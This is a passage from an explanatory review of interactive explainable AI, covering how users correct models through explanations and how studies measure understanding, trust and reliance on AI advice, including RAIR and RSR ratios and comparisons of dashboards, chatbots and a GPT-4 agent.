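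If the penalty used only the log probability of pneumonia instead of summing over both classes, it would be about 0.009 for this X-ray, and a confident model could rely on the marker with almost no penalty. However, the summed penalty disappears when *p* is 0.5, however large the marker's weight, so it is poorly suited to a system like CAIPI, which queries users mainly about cases where the model is uncertain.

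Teso and Kersting measured 85% test accuracy on the clothing pictures with this penalty, about the same as with counterexamples. The penalty doesn't enlarge the training data, but it needs a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to plant research in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. Their network classified images of sugar beet leaves as healthy or diseased, but the explanations showed that it relied on areas outside the leaf. Marking these areas as irrelevant and adding the penalty made it rely on the leaf tissue instead. This is better evidence than tests with planted patches, because the fault arose in real scientific data. The repair should be tested on leaves photographed against a different background, since the original background helps classify images from the same laboratory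 and accuracy on those would be a poor measure.

### Correcting findings and rules

A doctor might find it easier to correct a medical finding than a region of pixels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the prediction into two stages so that users can correct the findings. For a knee X-ray, the first stage estimates findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the second predicts the severity of the arthritis from those findings alone. If the model reports a bone spur and the radiologist sees none, she can overwrite the finding, and the predicted severity changes immediately.

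By itself, her correction fixes the prediction for this patient but doesn't change the model. The next X-ray with a similar smudge may lead to the same false finding of a bone spur, unless the system saves her correction and retrains the first stage on it. She also can't correct a finding that the designers left off the list, and somebody has to label the findings in the training images.

In *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine* (Schmid and Finzel, 2020), the user corrects logical rules that the system has learned from examples. The system explains a decision by citing the rule behind it. The user can object to part of the rule, and the objection becomes a constraint when the system learns the rules again. For the heart patient, the rule might be that a heart rate below 130 during exercise indicates disease. The doctor could require the rule to add "and the patient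 takes no beta-blocker", provided the records include medication. She could not express this exception by marking heart rate as irrelevant. The method is harder to apply to scans, because the image must first be translated into statements that a rule can use.

People can find such readable descriptions easy to correct and still leave some errors in them. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system physical activities by demonstrating them and talking through each step. The system presented what it had learned in the same form, and they corrected it. Eighteen found this easy. Their corrections made the learned programs about 17% more complete on average, but the 7% gain in correctness could have been due to chance. Sixteen had time for only one round of corrections, so more rounds might have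 helped.

### When the person is wrong

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) observe in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* that most of this research concerns how to build feedback into a model and neglects the people who give it. They ran two online experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a face and a box showing where an image classifier had supposedly found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could decide how often the boxes were wrong.

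In the first experiment, 24 of the 40 boxes were in the right place. People's corrections raised the boxes' average coverage of the true face area from 65% to about 76%. Average coverage rose from 12.5% to 69% for the misplaced boxes, but people also moved boxes that had been right, and coverage for those fell from 100% to 80%.

Whether such feedback helps therefore depends on how good the model already is. If people had performed the same way with a classifier that was right 80% of the time, their corrections would have reduced average coverage from about 83% to 78%. A doctor trying to improve on an accurate AI has the same difficulty, but mistakes in feedback would also enter the training data and affect later cases. The blur and the time limit made this task harder than much real marking, and people reached 88% on the easier photographs.

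Pesenti and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the order of the model's errors would bias the feedback. It made little difference whether participants saw most of the errors early or late. That is reassuring for systems that choose the order of cases themselves, as CAIPI does.

### Health workers and a diabetes model

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether health workers could improve a real model. The 70 participants were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees with experience of diabetes care, nearly all under 30. The model predicted diabetes from the records of 768 women and was right on 80% of the test records. Each participant had 15 minutes to improve its accuracy. They could leave out inputs, restrict the range of values, or accept automatic repairs to the data, and then retrain the model.

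One group had a dashboard that explained the training data, including its gaps and extreme values. Another had one that explained the model, for example by ranking the inputs by importance. A third group, of 18 people, had both. In the third group, 89% raised the model's accuracy, compared with 59% of those who saw only the data explanations and 40% of those who saw only the model explanations. The third group also reported a heavier workload. The groups did not differ significantly in their understanding of the system or their trust in it.

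The data explanations helped because participants could apply clinical knowledge more easily to patients' records than to importance scores. A nurse knows that some measurements cannot be zero in a living patient. One participant who saw the many zeros thought that "maybe it's not the patients, but instead, there's something wrong in the system". In the group with both kinds of explanation, 75% of the participants' own changes raised the model's accuracy above its starting point, compared with 59% of automatic repairs.

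These figures probably overstate the participants' gains. Participants saw the accuracy on the test records after every attempt and were told to keep the best attempt. Trying enough settings and keeping the highest score usually produces some gain by luck, which may not carry over to new patients. A second set of records, hidden until the end, would have shown how much of the gain was real. Every group had explanations, so the study did not measure how well people would have done with the controls alone.

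In separate interviews with 30 health workers, six of the ten who saw only the model explanations worried that a wrong change could lead to poor predictions. One participant proposed that individuals only suggest changes, and that a group of nurses and doctors try them out before accepting or declining them.

### Loan decisions and other people's corrections

Those worries were justified in a study of loan decisions. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic model on decisions about 1,000 loan applications. The model accepted foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens. This ratio is called disparate impact, and a value below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of discrimination. The ratio in the bank's original decisions was 0.854, so training had widened the gap.

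The researchers recruited 388 members of the public online and gave them 20 minutes to judge whether the system was fair. Participants could see the weight of each input and compare similar applications. They could also suggest new weights, and 230 did. Participants seemed to notice the problem, as they judged a larger share of decisions unfair when the applicant was a foreigner.

When Nakao and colleagues combined all the suggestions, disparate impact rose to 0.814, just above the threshold. Applied separately, the suggestions of 115 people made the model fairer on this measure (an average of 0.91), and those of another 115 made it less fair (an average of 0.63). The combined model improved because the good suggestions raised the figure by more than the bad ones lowered it. An individual applicant given the same controls would have been as likely to increase the discrimination as to reduce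 it.

The two halves did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality. They differed on other inputs, such as the type of loan and the level of credit risk, so many people probably changed the treatment of foreigners without realising it. They could not see this effect because the prototype stored their suggestions and the researchers applied them afterwards. A system that showed the effect of each change immediately, as EluciDebug does, might have let some people catch their mistakes.

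A lending model's disparate impact can improve without the model getting better, since approving every application would give a perfect 1. The original model was also weak, with a balanced accuracy of 0.618, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A bank or hospital that accepts corrections should check each one for accuracy as well as fairness, on cases the person who suggested it has not seen, before it affects anybody. Pooling several people's suggestions also seems wise, though a single pooled result is weak evidence for it.

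Few clinicians can yet correct a model in their everyday work. PIP-Net, for example, classifies medical images by visual parts that people can recognise, but Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback Between Medical Experts* (2025) that nobody had developed an interface to connect such models with real clinical workflows.

### Does correcting a model lower trust in it?

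Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that letting people correct a model reduced their trust in it and made them think it was less accurate. This may be because people who spend a session fixing errors remember the errors. If so, people whose corrections improved a model might be less likely than others to believe that it had improved.

Lower trust can also be the right response. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same series of predictions three times. Without explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations gradually settled on the correct rule and fell to 12% when the explanations stayed wrong. The students only watched, so their doubts came from what they saw in the explanations, not from the effort of correcting the system.

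Everyone in the experiments by Pesenti and colleagues gave feedback, so those experiments cannot test Honeycutt's finding. They show, however, that what people say about a model can differ from how they treat its output. In the second experiment, people corrected one set of boxes, waited while the model supposedly learned from their feedback, and then corrected another set. The first set was 40% right for some people and 80% right for others, while the second set was the same for everyone. In the first set, people's final boxes matched the model's much more closely when the model was better. In the second, the groups agreed with the model about equally, at 61% to 63%, so a bad first session had not made people reject good boxes later. Yet questionnaire ratings in the second session stayed low across groups, at about 3.4 out of 7.

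## How are usefulness, understanding and trust measured?

A study's conclusion often depends on what the researchers measured, because people's ratings of a model can differ from how they treat its output. It also depends on who took part and what they had to do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by participants and task. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task. Cardiologists might diagnose patients with and without the heart model's explanations while researchers count the mistakes. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task. Volunteers with no medical training might choose the better of two explanations, or predict what the model will output. A functionally grounded evaluation has no participants, and a program calculates a stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs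 an explanation mentions.

Counting inputs makes sense only if somebody has shown that people do better with shorter explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommended functional tests mainly for types of explanation that researchers had already tested on people.

Few researchers test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation with people.

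Tests with people are uncommon, but the true share is probably much higher than 0.7%. The search only counted papers that used a word like "human" or "user" just before one of a few others, such as "test", "trial" or "feedback". "Study" was not among them, so the search missed papers whose abstracts mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%, but they also cite Nauta and colleagues' survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which had tested with users.

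Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many researchers simply asked something like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

### What people say about an explanation

Questionnaires are the easiest way to involve people. Hoffman and colleagues developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which users rate statements about whether an explanation is, for example, useful and detailed enough. Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020. It has ten statements about how well an explanation conveys the causes behind a result. Users rate each from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50. One statement is about whether users can change the level of detail on demand, so an interactive system can score higher than a static one just by having that control.

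These ratings are worth collecting because a doctor who finds an explanation tiresome will stop opening it. But users may give high ratings to an explanation that they have misunderstood or that misdescribes the model.

Trust questionnaires are also difficult to interpret because a high score is good only if the system deserves to be trusted. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 user studies and found that the most common ready-made questionnaire was Trust in Automation. Many researchers instead ask users how much they agree with a single sentence, such as "I trust the system's recommendation". A low rating might then mean that the user thinks the system is inaccurate, or only that she feels uneasy using it.

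Trust is also a fairly weak predictor of behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's answers about relying on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how much they followed its advice, so the answers accounted for only 18% of the variation. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who saw explanations switched to correct advice more often than those who saw only the advice, but a trust questionnaire alone would have missed this effect because average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

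Many researchers measure workload with NASA-TLX, on which people rate, for example, mental demand and effort. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how the decisions turned out, because a doctor may report a light workload either when the explanation is excellent or when they accept every prediction without thinking. The time people take is hard to interpret for the same reason, but it still matters in practice, since a tool that doubles the length of each consultation needs to bring a large benefit.

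### What people understand

Simulatability tests check whether people have learned how a model behaves. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts the model's output. For example, a doctor who had spent half an hour with the heart model's explanations would read new patients' records and say whether the model puts each patient above or below 50%. The right answer is whatever the model predicts, even if the model is wrong about the patient. In counterfactual simulation, the doctor also sees the prediction and says what would have to change to reverse it.

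Tests of understanding can easily give misleadingly high scores. If a doctor has to predict the model's output while the explanation is still on the screen, and its attribution scores add up to that output, she can do the sum without understanding the model. She can also rely on her medical knowledge. Suppose that she and the model would each diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly. If she gives her own diagnoses, she will match the model on at least 80 patients, even if she has never seen an explanation. One solution is to calculate a separate score for the cases that the model gets wrong, a test that Rong and colleagues call failure prediction.

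Forward simulation doesn't suit every model. For example, nobody can work out from the pixels of an X-ray what a neural network will predict. Researchers have tried easier questions, such as which inputs the model uses, or whether raising a particular input would raise the prediction. The choice of test can affect the result. Rong and colleagues describe a study that found a difference between explanations when people had to change an input to alter the prediction, but not when they had to predict the output.

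Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them. In several studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, what people thought they understood did not match how they did on a test. In one study, people became less sure of their understanding once they had to apply it.

A doctor who can predict the model's output is better able to notice when it is about to make a mistake, but she may still not overrule it. Finding out whether she does requires a record of her decisions.

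### What people decide

The most direct measure of usefulness is decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that 16 of 22 studies of reliance used it. But accuracy alone does not show how people used the AI's advice.

Suppose a user makes 20 yes-or-no decisions. After each one, she sees the AI's answer and may change her own. The AI is right in 14 of the 20 cases. She always keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it.

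| | Cases | Right before the advice | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, user starts right | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| AI right, user starts wrong | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| AI wrong, user starts right | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| AI wrong, user starts wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 14 |

Her accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, so the advice seems to have helped a little. However, the AI alone would also have scored 70%. Researchers use several ratios to find out what went wrong, including relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), both introduced by Schemmer and colleagues.

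| Measure | Ratio | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 |
| Switch fraction | Decisions changed to match the AI ÷ decisions on which the user and the AI first disagreed | 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78 |
| RAIR | Switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the user started wrong and the AI was right | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
| RSR | Correct answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the user started right and the AI was wrong | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

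An agreement fraction of 0.90 looks like heavy reliance, but the user and the AI already agreed on 11 of those 18 cases before she saw its advice. The switch fraction leaves such cases out, though it treats a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. RAIR and RSR separate these. Together with the starting point, they determine the number of correct decisions at the end:

$$\text{correct after}=\text{correct before}+\text{RAIR}\cdot n_1-(1-\text{RSR})\cdot n_2$$

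Here *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of cases where the user started wrong and the AI was right, and *n*<sub>2</sub> is the number where she started right and the AI was wrong. In the example, that is 13 + 0.8 × 5 − 0.75 × 4 = 14. If she had kept all her correct answers despite the AI's wrong advice, her RSR would have been 1. She would then have finished with 17 correct decisions, or 85%, far better than either she or the AI did alone.

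The two ratios should be read together, because someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who always ignores it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Comparing how often people switch to correct advice with how often they switch to wrong advice helps show whether they can tell the two apart. The user in the example switched to correct advice 80% of the time and to wrong advice 75% of the time, so she could hardly tell good advice from bad.

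This check suggests a less favourable reading of the hotel review experiment than Schemmer and colleagues gave. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice 30% of the time (the RAIR) and to wrong advice 28% of the time (an RSR of 72%). Most likely they tended to stick with their first answer whatever the AI advised, though Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the switching rates were 39% and 31%, which is at least some sign that participants could tell correct advice from wrong advice.

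Explanations can also improve one ratio and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature attributions alone, but a lower RSR than either explanations without examples or no explanation.

A single overall figure for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised this figure by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the overall figure.

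Percentages for over-reliance can also mislead, because researchers calculate them differently and the same behaviour can produce different figures. The user in the example ended up with the AI's answer in five of the six cases where the AI was wrong, or 83%. Schemmer and colleagues would leave out the two cases where she started with the same wrong answer, which makes it three of four, or 75%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides those three cases by all nine initial disagreements, which comes to 33%.

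### Designing a study that can answer the question

To calculate RAIR and RSR, researchers need participants to record a decision before they see the advice. If a doctor sees a prediction of disease and then diagnoses disease, researchers can't tell whether the AI persuaded her or she would have made the same diagnosis anyway. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step procedure. It is somewhat less realistic, since software on a ward usually shows its prediction straight away. Committing to an answer first may also make people think harder, or make them reluctant to change their minds.

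Researchers also need a group that gets the AI's advice without any explanation. Rong and colleagues point out that if a study only compares explanations with each other, one will always come out best, even if all of them are useless. Adding a group that sees random explanations also helps, because it shows whether the content matters or people are just reassured by seeing any explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a more demanding test, which is to compare the explanations with ones written by people.

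A test of interactivity itself should give both groups access to the same explanation content. Suppose one group of doctors gets a chart of SHAP scores, while the other gets a chatbot that offers SHAP scores, counterfactuals and what-if analysis. If the chatbot group makes better decisions, the reason may be the counterfactuals, which would have worked just as well on paper. A fairer test would give the static group all the same material in print. Even then, the doctors with the chatbot choose what to look at and probably spend longer on it. Researchers could separate the effect of choosing by showing each person in the static group exactly what a partner in the interactive group called up.

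Choosing participants involves a harder compromise between numbers and expertise. In 20 of the 22 reliance studies, participants were lay people or crowd workers, who are cheap to recruit in large numbers (the average was 309 per study). But a crowd worker judging a hotel review has less knowledge for checking the AI's advice than a cardiologist judging a heart patient, and much less at stake. Results from simplified tasks also may not carry over to real applications. Rong and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that people may prefer one explanation in a simulated task and another in the real application. Experts are the right people to test, but they are scarce, and many studies of experts have only five to ten participants.

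Finally, the AI has to make enough mistakes. The RSR in the example is calculated from four cases, so keeping one more correct answer would have doubled it to 0.5. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a researcher would need about 120 cases per person to get the same six errors. Schemmer and colleagues avoided needing so many cases by choosing reviews on which their AI was wrong half the time. It was right on 86% of reviews overall, so a random sample of 16, the number each participant judged, would have contained about two errors.

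Selecting cases this way is sensible but has side effects. Accuracy on the selected cases does not indicate accuracy in real use, where good advice is much more common. People who find out that an AI is wrong half the time will also become wary of it. Schemmer and colleagues limited this wariness by giving no feedback during the main task, although doctors at work eventually learn about some of their mistakes.

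### What researchers do in practice

Few studies in healthcare meet these standards. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies found in a May 2024 search. All but seven included people with formal medical knowledge, which is a strength, though the review had excluded studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. The studies averaged only 34.5 participants, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Only six of those 21 reported the small sample as a limitation.

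With 16 people split into two equal groups, a standard statistical test can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or larger. Detecting the average benefit of AI help that Vaccaro and colleagues found, 0.64 standard deviations, would take about 40 people in each group. A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Studies in which each person tries every version need fewer participants, but they must account for people improving with practice.

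Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend that researchers who can find only a few experts interview them thoroughly instead of calculating averages. That seems right, since a satisfaction score would not have revealed the worry about transfusions that the cardiologist expressed in interviews with Haas and colleagues.

The measures were often weak as well. Thirty-three of the 82 studies assessed understanding, but 17 of these relied only on users' self-reports. Just three examined what users knew, two with questionnaires and one with open questions. Twenty studies looked at workload, and only five of them used the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Most researchers wrote their own questionnaires and hardly any reused questions from earlier work, so trust scores can't be compared across studies. Eighteen of the systems had some interactive element, which could be as little as a tooltip, but only two of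 those studies assessed whether users felt in control.

Reviews also differ in how they name measures. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues count only two studies of "reliance", which they define as willingness to hand control to the machine. They classify changes in people's decisions under "explanation power", which 15 studies covered. Rong and colleagues use "observed trust" for how often people agree with a model. Anyone comparing reviews therefore has to check what the researchers recorded as well as the name they gave it.

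Across all fields, Rong and colleagues found that explanations usually improved people's sense of understanding, but results on tests of understanding were mixed. About half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation found that explanations increased trust. Rong and colleagues also concluded that interactivity improved trust, understanding and usability. However, more trust in a system that is often wrong could make decisions worse.

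Interactive systems also raise a problem that the ratios were not designed for, because the advice can change while the person is using it. If the doctor edits the heart patient's ST depression, sees the predicted risk drop from 70% to 40% and decides that he has no disease, she has rejected the model's first prediction but followed its second. Raees and Papangelis list reliance on advice that users can contest or change as a gap in the research. Until there is an agreed method, researchers need to decide before collecting data which prediction counts as the advice. The prediction for the patient's unedited record is the natural choice, unless the doctor's edit corrected a mistake in that record.

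## Do interactive explanations work better than static ones outside medicine?

In the broadest review, Bertrand and colleagues cautiously conclude that interactive explanations work better than static ones. People and AI performed better together with interactive explanations but took longer, and people rated these explanations as more useful. Results on mental workload and overconfidence conflicted.

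"Performance" covers several things, though. Someone who has learned to predict a model's output may still be unable to tell when it is wrong. In the individual experiments, interactive explanations did fairly well at teaching people how a model behaves but much less well at improving their decisions.

### Learning how a model behaves

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested 199 people online with a model that sorted applicants for a master's degree into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. The linear model multiplied each of 15 attributes, such as test scores, by a weight and added up the results.

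Some participants could edit an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed, while others could only scroll through fixed profiles. Half of each group also had a chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control group got only a list of the attributes. Everyone took a 12-question quiz about what the model would do. For three questions, the researchers hid the attributes' names so that nobody could answer from a general belief, such as that high grades help.

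| What people saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Editable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Editable profiles and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Participants who could edit the profiles gave 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers and took a little over four minutes longer. The paper's own figures are slightly higher, at 2.06 answers and 4.75 minutes, apparently because their baseline includes the control group.

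People who could edit profiles also felt they understood the model better. The chart improved quiz scores but didn't make people feel they understood the model better, perhaps because it showed them how complicated the model was. Trust was about the same in all five groups. Some participants objected to an algorithm deciding at all, and learning how the model works doesn't answer that objection. One was still "uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision".

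Some of the gain may have come from people looking up answers. Cheng and colleagues timed people "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", and anyone whose interface let them edit profiles could have entered the applicant from a question and read the decision.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by removing the explanations before the final test. The study recruited 200 lay people to learn how a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a static report that answered a fixed set of questions, such as which attributes mattered most and what would have changed the prediction. The other group clicked on the same questions and got the same answers one at a time in a chat window.

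Participants first guessed the model's predictions from intuition alone. In the learning phase, they guessed again, saw the prediction and the explanations, and then predicted the output for a slightly altered case. Finally, they guessed the predictions for the original cases again, without explanations. The groups started about equal, but the dialogue group did significantly better at the end. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Members of the dialogue group did not feel that they understood more, and they were no more confident.

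This study gives the best evidence that interaction itself helps people understand a model, since both groups could see the same content. Its main weakness is that the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people. Mindlin and colleagues dropped those who rushed or failed attention checks, which is normal. But they also dropped people who justified their final answers by "work-life balance", a random attribute they had added that had no effect on the prediction. Someone who gives that reason may have been careless, but may also have misunderstood the model, and the study was meant to measure understanding. The exclusions could have favoured either group.

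The researchers also compared the 15 dialogue users who improved most with the 15 who improved least. The first group asked more questions, especially about what happens when a single attribute changes, and typically began by asking which attributes mattered most. But both groups rated the answers about single attributes as the least useful, so users' preferences may be a poor guide to which explanations to offer. The comparison doesn't prove that the questions caused the improvement, because people who ask more questions may simply be more interested.

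### Follow-up questions to a human expert

The chat window in that experiment offered only questions the designers had foreseen. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), people could ask anything they liked. Machine learning experts posing as an AI system answered them, a common way to find out whether a technology would be worth building.

The 120 participants had to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three gave the same label for each of five pictures, so participants could tell which was most accurate only from the explanations. For a picture of a Siamese cat, for example, the most accurate classifier relied on the cat's head and body, while a less accurate one relied partly on the background. Some participants saw explanations from LIME, and others saw heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM.

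After choosing, half of the participants chatted with an expert about the explanations. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a chat, reading the explanations on their own. Everyone then chose again.

| Explanation method | Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Chat | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Chat | 82% | 92% |
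| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

Guessing would have produced about 33%, so people could barely use the LIME explanations at first. The chats also raised people's trust in the explanation methods by about 0.8 points out of 7, while reading made little difference.

The experiment shows that a knowledgeable tutor helps, but the chat group also received information that the readers did not. Many of the 397 questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or how the explanation method works. A printed page answering the most common ones might have produced much of the improvement. Current language models could also answer most of these questions, but the experiment did not test whether people would learn as much from them.

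Zhang and colleagues also selected pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, so a participant who learned to prefer the classifier with sensible explanations would always choose correctly. A real classifier can give a sensible explanation for a wrong prediction, but participants never encountered such a case.

### Predicting reoffending

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, used three tasks to test whether interaction improves decisions about people. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. In the second, which used the COMPAS dataset, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from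 a list of five.

Each task had 1,296 online participants, split evenly among six versions. The static version highlighted the important features and showed the AI's prediction. In the interactive version, people could also edit a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed. Some groups had this help only while training, and others also had it during the 20 test cases.

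People given interactive explanations were no more accurate than people given static ones in any of the tasks, and no less likely to accept wrong predictions. The experiment had 216 people in each version, enough to detect fairly small effects, so this is stronger evidence than a null result from a small study. In both crime tasks, people still found the assistance more useful when it was interactive. People given interactive explanations also took longer, 12 minutes compared with 7 for everyone else, but the faster group included people who had no AI help.

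Interaction may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong features. Liu and colleagues asked participants in the crime tasks which three features had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three best predictors in the data. In the COMPAS task, they were more likely to name race and sex. Race was among the strongest predictors in that dataset, so some participants may have learned a real pattern. But the researchers included race to see how people would use it, and advised against using it in a deployed system.

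A pilot with 15 people suggests another reason for the lack of improvement. Some participants ignored the controls unless prompted, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The team added a video demonstration and a reminder to use the controls before the main experiment, so a lack of instructions alone doesn't explain the null result.

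The crime tasks also left little room for any explanation to help. The AI predicted correctly about two-thirds of the time for defendants in the age range it was trained on, and about 55% of the time for younger ones, where guessing would have scored 50%. The seven facts given about each defendant leave out much of what determines whether someone reoffends, so a person could learn exactly how the model uses those facts and still be unable to tell which predictions were wrong.

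### Loan decisions with a dashboard, a chatbot or an agent

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, looked more closely at how people use an AI's advice. They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their minds. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's advice was correct for seven of the ten. In a pilot, 20 people without AI advice were correct about 60% of the time.

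The participants were in five groups of 61 or 62:

- The control group saw the AI's advice without any explanation.
- The dashboard group could open five tools: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, a what-if editor, a plot of how each input affects predictions in general, and a path through a decision tree.
- The chatbot group reached the same five tools by choosing questions from a menu.
- The evaluative chatbot group had the same menu, but the chatbot also compared the model's explanations with the three factors that the person had named as most important to their first decision.
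- The agent group could type any question. GPT-4 chose from the same five tools and wrote a reply based on the results.

The table shows the averages for each group. RAIR measures switches to correct advice, and RSR measures correct answers kept against wrong advice.

| | Control | Dashboard | Chatbot | Evaluative chatbot | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
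| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final answers matching the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

People followed the AI more with every kind of interactive explanation, including when the AI was wrong. RSR was significantly lower in all four groups than in the control group, and significantly lower with the agent than with the dashboard. The benefit is less certain, because only the chatbot group had a significantly higher RAIR than the control group. The overall test for RAIR (*p* = 0.026) also did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set to account for testing several hypotheses.

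The control group switched to wrong advice 43% of the time (1 minus RSR), but to correct advice only 35% of the time. In the agent group, the figures were 89% and 48%. No group showed any sign that it could tell good advice from bad. These ratios are rough because the AI was wrong only three times for each participant, but the difference in RSR between the control group (0.57) and the agent group (0.11) is too large to dismiss for that reason.

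Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. For example, a person might start with six right answers and disagree with the AI about three applicants, two of whom the AI judges correctly and one of whom she does. At the control group's rates, she would gain 0.70 correct answers on average by switching to good advice and lose 0.43 by switching to bad advice, for a final score of 6.27. At the agent group's rates, she would gain 0.96 and lose 0.89, for a final score of 6.07.

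But if the AI were wrong about two of the three, she would finish with 5.49 correct answers at the control group's rates and 4.70 at the agent group's. A bank that looked only at accuracy might conclude that the agent was harmless, and discover the harm only when its model began to make more mistakes. Even in the experiment, every group scored below the 70% they could have achieved by always accepting the AI's advice.

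He and colleagues write in their abstract that the chatbot gave people a better understanding than the dashboard, but their test of that hypothesis found no significant difference. The agent group scored significantly worse than the other three interactive groups on "objective feature understanding", which compares the factors people named as most important to their own decisions with the ranking from SHAP. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score low, so this is a questionable test of understanding. The agent group's low score does suggest that people in it often accepted the AI's answer without relying on the same factors.

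The agent group was the least able to resist wrong advice, but trust ratings would not have revealed this. People who used the dashboard or either menu-based chatbot rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than the control group did. The agent group's ratings tended to be lower than those of the other interactive groups, but not significantly so.

The evaluative chatbot did not significantly change trust or reliance compared with the ordinary one. This was a limited test of Miller's "evaluative AI", which is meant to work without a recommendation. But participants still saw a recommendation, and the chatbot compared their reasons with explanations of it.

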